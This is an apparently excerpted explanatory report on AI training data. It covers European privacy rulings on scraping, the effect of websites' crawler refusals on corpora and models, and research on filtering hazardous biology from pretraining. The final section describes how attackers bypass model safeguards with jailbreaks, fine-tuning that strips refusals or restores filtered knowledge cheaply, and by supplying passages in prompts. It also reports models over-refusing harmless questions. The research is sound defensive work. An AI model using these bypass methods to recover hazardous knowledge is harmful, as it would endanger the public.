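The resident's broken hip is health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. It bans processing data about health, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar matters unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but not what a newspaper or neighbour published about them.

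Applied literally, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data could make web-scale training unlawful, because no filter will find every mention of an illness. The EDPB points to a possible limit in *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The Court held that the ban binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks similar reasoning could apply to sensitive data that a training crawler collects by accident, provided the developer filters before collection, deletes what it finds afterwards and works to keep such data out of the model's answers.

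The comparison with search engines is imperfect because a search engine can remove a link when someone complains, but a developer can't easily remove a fact from a trained model, as the EDPB acknowledges.

### X and Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many US technology companies because their main EU offices are in Ireland. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

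X made the undertaking permanent in September. The Journal reports that it promised to delete the data from those three months and not process it for Grok. But according to the Data Protection Commission (2024), the judge had remarked in August that the data was already being used to train Grok, and neither account mentions an order to withdraw or retrain a model. The undertaking also didn't settle whether X could use other posts. In April 2025 the regulator opened a wider inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

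### Meta and its users' public posts

Meta told the Irish regulator in March 2024 that it planned to train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. It paused the plan that June, before training was due to start, after the regulator and others objected. Meta then added safeguards, which included letting users object and removing some identifying details. It announced a new start date of 27 May 2025. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction.

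The court refused in May 2025 after a preliminary review. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in an assistant suited to regional habits, and that artificial or anonymous data would probably not serve this purpose as well. In balancing the interests, it found that users who posted after 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced, had reason to expect AI training. It didn't find that users who posted earlier could have expected this, but they could still object or make their posts private.

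This protection didn't extend to everyone. If a friend posted about the resident's broken hip, only the friend could object or hide the post, and nobody could object on behalf of institutional accounts such as those of schools. The court still allowed the training because it considered the risk to any one person low. It read the Article 9 ban less strictly than the EDPB later did, holding that the ban applied to sensitive data collected unintentionally only once the affected person asked for its removal. It added that a court hearing the full case might need to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

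Regulatory pressure kept users' posts out of Meta's AI training for almost a year. After that, Meta's commitments excluded private posts and those of users who objected, but most public posts could be used. An ordinary scraper can't rely on the Cologne ruling with much confidence, because Meta could notify its users and give them an objection form, whereas a crawler's operator usually has no contact with the people whose pages it copies. The judges described scraping as more intrusive for this reason.

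### Italy and OpenAI

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted earlier but had less effect on training data. On 30 March 2023, after a data leak at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It conditionally suspended the ban in April. OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy information and a form that let people in the EU refuse the use of their personal data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. The ban interrupted a chatbot that was already trained, and it is unclear how much data the form kept out of later models.

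In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company hadn't identified a legal basis for training before it began. Rome's court of first instance (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether the training was lawful.

The deciding issue was the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, a month after the Garante opened its formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before then. The Rome court ruled that the Garante should have handed over the case because there was no final decision when Ireland became the lead country.

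ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up the unresolved allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that the regulator can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If that is right, a company could escape a pending fine by opening an EU office in time, and no other regulator could take over the case. The Court of Justice may have to choose between the two readings.

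The annulled fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch period of generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It also credits regulators with practical changes, such as OpenAI's opt-out and Meta's pause. Regulators have had more success negotiating with companies than obtaining rulings that would bind other companies.

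### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state expressly that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Developers would still have to pass the balancing test, and people would gain an unconditional right to object to the use of their data. Current law sometimes allows a developer to refuse an objection for compelling reasons.

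The proposal would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data left in AI training sets or models. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could instead prevent the data from appearing in the model's output. The exception would give the EDPB's search engine analogy a firmer legal basis, but it would leave the resident somewhat less protected, because information about their broken hip could stay in a model as long as it didn't appear in the output.

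DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) reports that the EU reached a deal in May 2026 on changes to the AI Act. The deal did not enact the Commission's proposed GDPR amendments, which were in a separate bill, and in July the EDPB was still applying the existing GDPR to scraping.

### Can a regulator order a model's deletion?

The US has no general federal privacy law, and California's privacy law excludes much publicly available information. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has made some companies delete models built on improperly obtained data.

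The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, resolved allegations that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had used some users' photos to develop face recognition technology. The order required it to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, the facial data it had extracted without users' express consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Deleting the models and algorithms deprives a company of what it gained from the data, which deleting the photos alone would not do.

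European regulators have a similar power. The EDPB accepts that they may order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, if that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. But if the developer can show that the finished model contains no personal data and that running it involves none, the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later operation.

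No such order appears to have been imposed on a frontier model, and none of the three European cases produced one. This is probably because the circumstances differ from Everalbum's. Everalbum had built a specific product from a known collection of its own users' photos, whereas one person's data is a minute part of a frontier model's training text, so deleting the model would destroy a great deal that came from lawful sources. Regulators would also have to show that a fine, an output filter or a promise about the next model wouldn't be enough. The threat of deletion may still help them in negotiations, but the larger the model, the more harm they would do by carrying it out.

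Regulators can act with less effort before training, as Ireland's did with Meta. They don't have to wait for a copyright owner to bring a claim or for evidence that a model repeats someone's text. But they have to learn of a company's plan to train in time, which is easier when a platform announces it to millions of users than when a developer scrapes the open web.

The remedy also covers only personal data. A developer that removes the resident's name and injury from the flood article can often keep the rest, including how the river rose and why the flood barrier failed. The GDPR does not apply to a technical document that contains no information about an identifiable person.

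## How much do refusals change what frontier models learn?

Refusals have so far closed off a modest share of the text that developers could otherwise train on, and small models trained without that text score about as well as those trained with it. Nobody outside the companies knows how much refusals change a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time), because developers rarely publish their training data. Researchers have instead studied websites' rules, public corpora, and models that are small or open enough to examine.

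### How much text do refusals cover?

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of these refusals. It used Internet Archive copies to track the robots.txt files and terms of service of the websites behind three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, from January 2016 to April 2024. Of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, 26.5 per cent had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample of sites.

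Counting websites understates how much text is restricted, because the largest sources refuse most often. The restricted share of all three corpora rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent in April 2024. Among the largest sources it reached 20 to 33 per cent, and news sites in that group had restricted nearly 45 per cent of their text.

Any one developer loses less than these figures suggest. Longpre and colleagues counted text as restricted if its site fully refused at least one crawler on their list, which covered several AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Sites that refused OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9 per cent of the text from C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3 per cent for Anthropic's and 4.1 per cent for Meta's. If both companies had obeyed every refusal, Meta would have lost about a sixth as much of this text as OpenAI, probably because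 fewer site owners knew its crawler's name.

Terms of service restrict far more text than robots.txt does. Longpre and colleagues estimated that between 43 and 53 per cent of the text in the three corpora came from sites whose terms rule out crawling or AI use, though the margins of error are wide. Most crawlers don't read those terms, and US courts have been reluctant to enforce them against visitors who never accepted them. If that changed, developers would lose several times as much text as they have lost to robots.txt.

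Most later studies count sites rather than text. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6 per cent of the million most visited websites fully refused GPTBot, as did 25.2 per cent of the top thousand. News publishers refuse much more often. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that roughly 75 per cent of the publishers in its sample had refused an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the top retailers. Lawenda's rates for ordinary European sites are even lower.

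Refusals by news sites are growing more slowly than before. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used the Internet Archive to track reputable news sites. The share that refused at least one AI crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to 50 per cent in January 2024, then to nearly 60 per cent by May 2025. Further growth in refusals will probably come mainly from ordinary sites whose platforms refuse crawlers for them.

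Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would close off another 2 to 4 per cent of the three corpora by April 2025. Two Swiss projects applied the robots.txt rules from January 2025 to English web text, and each removed about 8 per cent. This is consistent with the forecast, although they used different corpora and lists of crawlers. The share is probably higher now, because Cloudflare has since changed its defaults and Shoptet added an opt-out to its shops in 2026.

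### What does compliance cost a model?

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested directly how refusals affect a model. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of "educational" web text, and made a second version without any document whose site refused one of the main AI training crawlers in January 2025. They then trained one model from scratch on each version. The models had the same design, with 1.5 billion parameters, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens. The training data for a third model also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4 per cent of the text.

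| Training text | Average score on ten general tests | Questions on facts from New York Times articles | Choosing the original wording of those articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5 | 28.9 | 50.6 |
| Without sites that refused | 42.8 | 27.5 | 48.6 |
| Without sites that refused or the listed news publishers | 42.6 | 27.3 | 48.9 |

Compliance made no clear difference to general ability. The compliant model led slightly, but only because of Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the compliant model would trail by about 0.3 points. Leaving out the news publishers also changed little. Fan and colleagues think this is because other sites republish the articles or report the same facts.

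The compliant model scored 1.4 points lower on the New York Times questions, but with 1,000 questions, a gap that small could be chance. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The compliant model also reproduced slightly shorter stretches of the newspaper's articles word for word.

Fan and colleagues found clearer gaps in two kinds of factual knowledge: facts usually set out in tables or lists, and claims altered to mislead a model. Medical text also seemed to matter. Late in a compliant model's training, the researchers put back the text of nine medical sites that had refused, including WebMD and the publisher BioMed Central. After 1.7 trillion tokens, this model scored 63.0 instead of 61.4 on questions about biomedical research, and 46.9 instead of 44.5 on a test of public health and science claims. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the same addition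 didn't improve the biomedical score. The modest gains plausibly appeared here because the nine sites held about ten times as much text as the ten news sites that the researchers put back separately.

The experiment probably understates how much refusals hurt a developer that is short of good text. All the models in the table were trained on the same number of tokens, so other pages replaced the missing ones in the compliant models' training data. This substitution works as long as there are enough pages of similar quality. A developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would have to repeat some of it, accept worse pages or generate synthetic text.

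The Apertus project, which involved some of the same researchers, honoured opt-outs at a much larger scale. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked robots.txt for the million English and the million non-English domains that had contributed the most text to two public corpora, and applied the current rules to crawls going back to 2013. They treated a site as open if its robots.txt was unavailable. The filter removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the non-English text.

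| Model | Average score on six tests of general language understanding |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 65.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 64.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 69.8 |

These scores, taken before the models were trained as chatbots, show that a developer can respect opt-outs and still match some well-known models of 2024. They don't measure how much performance is lost by respecting opt-outs, because the models differ in many ways besides their developers' treatment of robots.txt, and the table has no Apertus model trained on unfiltered text. The tests are also too easy to reveal much, since the 70-billion-parameter Apertus scores less than two points above a version with about a ninth of its parameters.

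Apertus did less well in everyday use. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that some users called it "unusable" within weeks of its launch. The Swiss institutions behind it released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, which Ibrahim finds is closing the gap with its rivals but still has weaknesses on key tasks. Respecting opt-outs may contribute to these weaknesses, but so might a smaller budget or less training as a chatbot.

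Neither project can show what a frontier model would lose. The 1.5-billion-parameter models scored barely above chance on some of the general tests, so they had little knowledge to lose. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 89.8 per cent of the New York Times questions without seeing the articles. It may have learned the facts from the newspaper, from copies of its articles or from other reports, and it may have guessed some answers from the wording of the questions.

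Refusals could affect larger models either more or less than smaller ones. Larger models memorise text more readily, so they could lose more when an article is missing. But they may also need fewer copies of a fact to learn it, which would make it easier to replace the newspaper with another source. Fan and colleagues do not settle the question.

### How refused text still gets in

Copies on other websites are the best-documented way that text from sites that refuse still reaches training data. Fan and colleagues searched their corpus, before and after removing the sites that had refused, for 50-word passages that also appeared on the New York Times website. The share of documents containing such a passage fell by only a quarter, from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. Many of the documents that still matched were republished articles, such as a report on Google's quantum computing laboratory that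 an Italian communications site had copied.

The same comparison gave a drop of about 9 per cent for Medical Xpress, a health news site, and 35 per cent for the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Some of this overlap isn't leakage, because Medical Xpress itself republishes press releases and agency reports, and one Stack Exchange match was a stanza of Poe's "The Raven", which Wikiquote also carries. But a developer that filters by website can't tell an original from a copy.

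Models can also learn from sites that now refuse crawlers if developers use older crawls. The Apertus team checked its older crawls against current rules, but most developers have no obvious reason to do so. A newspaper that refused GPTBot in 2024 has therefore done more to protect its newer articles than its archive. If many newspapers did the same, models would learn about older events from the original reporting and about newer ones from secondhand accounts.

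Users of some datasets download material from sites that have refused AI crawlers. CommonPool lists the addresses of pictures, not the pictures themselves, so each user has to download them. As Lee and colleagues point out, the user's software doesn't identify itself as GPTBot or CCBot by default, so rules against those names don't apply to it. In the part of the collection they examined, sites that fully refused GPTBot hosted about 538,000 pictures, while sites that fully refused crawlers not named in their rules hosted only about 19,000. Sites that now refuse CCBot hosted about 314,000, which may be in the collection because the sites' owners changed the rules after Common Crawl had visited. Nobody knows how many companies trained on these pictures.

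A publisher may also refuse crawlers as a step towards selling a licence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers refuse the popular AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's, and attributed this to licensing agreements. These newspapers' refusals have more effect on which company gets the text than on whether a frontier model learns from it. But robots.txt doesn't show whether a licence covers training or only the display of articles in ChatGPT's answers. It also doesn't show whether a publisher that refuses every crawler delivers its articles to a licensed developer another way.

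Developers can also buy scraped text from a supplier. The best evidence for this is the New York Times's accusation against Brave, which no court has tested. These contracts are usually private, so outsiders can't estimate how much text is sold this way.

Text may also reach models through users' conversations, if a company trains on them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 6.5 per cent of the top million sites refused ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages during conversations, while 10.6 per cent refused GPTBot, which collects training data. They describe conversations as a possible route into training but didn't measure it.

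Text written by AI models is the hardest route to trace. If one model learned about the flood from the newspaper and a developer used its answers to train another, the second model could learn the same facts without ever seeing the article. Even for Apertus, with its strict filter, Hernández-Cano and colleagues added a synthetic set of instructions and tasks to the last stage of pretraining, and later trained the model partly on answers written by other language models. A filter based on robots.txt can't screen such text, because there is no website to check.

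### Do refusals make training data less reliable?

Reliable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones, so crawlers that obey refusals may collect a worse selection of news. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reputable with 710 that it rates as sources of misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while the misinformation sites named fewer than one. The two groups behaved alike among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites but differed among less visited ones, so popularity explains only part of the gap.

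Technical blocks narrow the difference between reputable and misinformation sites. When the researchers requested pages under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 24.8 per cent of the reputable sites and 25.6 per cent of the misinformation sites blocked the requests. Perhaps hosting companies or security services set up many of these blocks, since the misinformation sites rarely mentioned the crawler in robots.txt. Anyone who looked only at robots.txt would therefore overestimate how open misinformation sites are to ClaudeBot.

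Sites in the political centre also refuse GPTBot more often than partisan ones, but the difference between left and right depends on how slant is measured. Using ratings from the same organisation, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0 per cent of neutral outlets refused GPTBot, compared with 19.6 per cent of left-leaning and 4.1 per cent of right-leaning ones. They also sorted about 15,000 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. On that measure, 18.5 per cent of sites with a mixed audience refused GPTBot, compared with about 7 per cent of sites at either political extreme.

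To see whether refusals had changed training data, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from 2020 and 2025. The share from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent, while the share from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7 to 31.0 per cent. They don't claim that refusals caused this. Partisan sites may have published more, or Common Crawl may have visited different pages. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper they report much larger increases when comparing the years before and after 2023. Over a similar period, the share of FineWeb that counts as educational grew from 8.3 to 9.7 per cent, so the corpus didn't get worse in every respect.

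Fan and colleagues isolated the effect of refusals by comparing the same corpus with and without the sites that refused. Removing those sites reduced the share of news articles and of science and technology content, and increased the share of personal blogs. Otherwise the mix of topics and formats hardly changed.

Neither Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues nor Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained a model, so their work doesn't show whether changes in the corpus change what a model learns. The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who found that the compliant model was worse at handling claims altered to mislead it. They think newspaper articles help with this, but their test used a small model and didn't measure political bias. Developers can also filter the text they collect, by leaving out known misinformation sites or giving reliable sources more weight, so text from a site that allows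 crawlers won't necessarily be used to train a frontier model.

### Can an outsider check whether a developer honoured an opt-out?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. California's AB 2013 has required a more general description since January 2026.

| | EU training-data summary | California's AB 2013 |
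|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians, if released or substantially changed since 2022 |
| Web sources | The top 10 per cent of scraped domains by amount of content, with a lower threshold for small companies | The sources or owners of the datasets, in a high-level summary |
| Licences and purchases | Whether the provider has commercial licences with rightholders | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
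| Synthetic text | Whether the provider used it, and a description | Whether the developer used it |
| Opt-outs | The measures the provider takes to respect them | No requirement |

The EU summary would be more useful to the newspaper, because large sources are the most likely both to refuse crawlers and to appear in the list of domains. But the list omits which pages the developer took and whether it took them before or after the site refused. A newspaper may be listed because of a lawful crawl from 2022. A small newspaper may fall below the threshold and not appear.

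The domain list also covers only scraping by the developer or on its behalf. If the developer got the flood article from a public corpus, the summary may name the corpus but not the newspaper. The newspaper could search the public version of the corpus for its article, but it couldn't tell whether the developer had later filtered the article out. Neither law requires a developer to publish a list of documents. The newspaper would learn even less under California's law, which lets a developer describe its sources in general terms.

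The newspaper can also check its server logs for visits from GPTBot after the refusal, but it can't tell from them whether OpenAI obtained a copy elsewhere. It could ask ChatGPT about the flood, but a correct answer might come from a web search or another newspaper's report. A wrong answer wouldn't prove that its own report was left out of the training data, because a model doesn't retain every detail of its training text.

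The newspaper could get better evidence by inventing a harmless fact, publishing it only on a page that refuses AI crawlers, and checking whether a later model repeats it with web search switched off. If the model did, the text had reached its training data somehow. The newspaper could also show each visiting crawler a different invented detail, as Seiden and colleagues did for chatbot answers, and might then learn who had collected the text. However, the next model may be months away and may not reproduce a detail that appeared only once in its training data.

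An outsider needs the training data, or a way to rebuild it, to fully check whether it includes a particular site. The Apertus team published the scripts that prepare its data, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the filtering and look for the site. Frontier developers have commercial reasons not to do the same. When xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's disclosure law, it argued that even the details the law requires were trade secrets.

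The European Commission can check whether a developer honored an opt-out more easily than the newspaper can, because it can demand the developer's internal documents. But it could do so only if the developer had recorded where each training document came from and when the crawler collected it.

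## Does removing hazardous text from training data make a model safer?

Filters that honour opt-outs remove text by website. To keep out hazardous content, meaning text that would materially help someone cause serious harm, a developer has to filter by subject and remove every copy it can find.

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned from its training data. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, and they screen questions and answers with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. The hazardous knowledge stays in the model's weights, so an attacker may still reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the safeguards. If the developer has published the weights, an attacker can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, often with only a few hundred updates to the weights. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model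 from learning the hazardous knowledge, so that an attacker who gets past the safeguards can't recover it.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the most detailed public test of this idea. The team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They didn't work with truly dangerous text. They used a proxy, biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, and tried to produce models that knew none of it:

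1. **Blocked terms.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the proxy topics. A simple program then searched the training corpus for those terms. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, which the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the documents that the search had caught. It estimated how likely each one was to contain proxy knowledge, and the team dropped those above a threshold.
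3. **Training from scratch.** The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from the unfiltered corpus and the others from filtered versions, with extra text to make up for what the filters had removed.

The classifier read only about a twelfth of the documents, so it used an estimated 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model did. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

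The strictest version removed every document that the search for blocked terms had caught, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage, which used more specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96 per cent there, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the search had caught.

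Filtering caused a large loss of knowledge, but only in one subject. O'Brien and colleagues measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of the proxy knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They saw no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

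The filtered models also resisted tampering. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of proxy text over 10,000 steps, the models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it didn't give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

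Ten thousand steps is still not many, as the team concedes. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 and that an attacker could reverse the filter for under $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text, which could cost far more than the computing. Making the WMDP collections and tests cost over $200,000. The filter therefore protects most against people who couldn't assemble such a collection, who are also the people a knowledgeable model would help most.

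### Supplying the missing text

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by writing 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asking each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A web search could supply the same passage, so a model that can browse may find information that its developer removed from the training data.

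Circuit breaking did better here because it impaired the models' use of such passages even when they contained the answer. Combining it with filtering also made the models more resistant to several other attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such passages.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a passage can also read it, so the model adds little. That is a fair answer for a single fact in one abstract, but it is less reassuring for an AI agent that can find dozens of papers, combine them and explain the result to a beginner. People now use frontier models in ways closer to the second case.

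A company that runs its model on its own servers has more control over this. It can screen searches and answers, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive science only for trusted users.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents can discard useful text along with the text it targets. Suppose an article about a flood spends one paragraph on how surgeons repaired a resident's hip. A developer who wanted a model without medical knowledge would have to drop the whole article or keep that paragraph.

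In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens from training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. A classifier marked each medical token in the corpus, and they tested two ways of handling the marked tokens, masking and removal. Masking leaves the tokens in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them.

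Token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability, and its advantage grew with model size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. The largest document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing. Both methods brought the largest models close to chance on two medical exams, with at most a slight loss in biology and none in other subjects.

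Token removal also withstood fine-tuning better. Rathi and Radford compared it and document filtering with a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Restoring medical ability in the largest models took 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after unlearning, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

### Filter errors

A stricter filter catches more hazardous text but usually discards more harmless text too, such as an article on growing vegetables that mentions pathogens. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. When they added more errors at random, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. In larger models, a stricter threshold could compensate for a poor classifier, but it also lowered the models' performance on everything else.

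Anthropic's researchers found that a classifier can do well in a test and fail on a real corpus. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled examples for the comparison, so they tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, did best. It was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they used it to recheck text flagged by a cheaper classifier, a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the cheaper classifier alone worked better.

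With that classifier, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Anthropic describes this as a 33 per cent reduction because the model's margin over guessing, which would score 25 per cent, shrank by a third. Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose didn't fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. The experiment supports filtering only weakly, because the unfiltered model, which Anthropic describes as medium-sized, scored just 8.7 points above guessing, and filtering left two thirds of that margin.

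In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed the broad agreement between Anthropic's results and those of *Deep Ignorance*, but found both hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

No public experiment has tested filtering on a model of frontier size, but the trend in smaller models is mostly encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, with and without viral proteins. Larger unfiltered models were much better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. With the same increase in size, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

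Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The price rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models. Those proteins are also in public databases, whereas an attacker retraining a language model has to collect and select the text.

These comparisons measure a filtered model against an unfiltered one of the same size, which can hide how capable the filtered model still is. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered language models widened with size, up to 5 billion parameters. They caution that the bigger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects that had been filtered out. Because the danger depends on what a model can do, a large filtered model could be more dangerous than a small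 unfiltered one.

Very capable models might also need less text to learn from. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a large enough model picked up a dangerous skill from the few documents that slipped past the filter. Such a model might also work out missing facts from harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter.

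### What do developers filter now?

Most leading developers do some filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but they publish little about it. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that mention removing harmful content before training. None of these documents explains precisely what the developer removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* likewise criticizes model cards, the documents published alongside models, for often omitting the amount of data filtered and the computing used to filter it.

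The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details from the training corpus. Beam's developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms in future filtering, so any weapons-related text that their general filters missed may have stayed in the corpus.

Without such details, nobody outside these companies can tell whether a model's poor answers on a hazardous subject come from filtered data, refusal training or a classifier that blocks the output. The difference matters most once a developer publishes the weights, because an attacker can then remove the classifier and fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

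### Keeping the knowledge under lock

Some researchers think that developers should keep hazardous knowledge in the model and control when the model reveals it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose a method called Token Inoculation. They train an existing model further on biology text in which a special marker precedes each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune it to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker when serving the public, so the model refuses.

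The experiments covered five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The main model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, fell from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. Its average score on ordinary biology, virology and non-science questions fell from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent. Training the same model only to refuse cut its WMDP-Bio score to 1.9 per cent, but its average on the ordinary questions dropped to 47.9 per cent because it refused harmless questions too. Typing the marker into a question didn't unlock the answers.

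With the marking method, the model refused 88 per cent of the hazardous questions when it had to write its own answers, but it also refused 30 per cent of the ordinary virology questions. Lee, Han and Yun compared the method with refusal training and unlearning, not with a model trained on filtered data, so their results don't establish that marking works better than filtering. They also assume that attackers never obtain the model's weights, which would still contain the hazardous knowledge.

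Their case against filtering is that a model has to understand hazardous material to refuse it precisely. In their experiments, models that retained more of this knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford's results seem to conflict with this. After refusal training, their models trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more general questions. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing general questions almost as often as medical ones.

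Both findings can be right. When a whole subject is off limits, a token-filtered model can easily refuse questions about it, because it only has to recognise a subject it never learned. Rathi and Radford's filtered models did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both within the filtered subject. A model that must refuse a few virology questions and answer the rest probably needs to have learned some virology.

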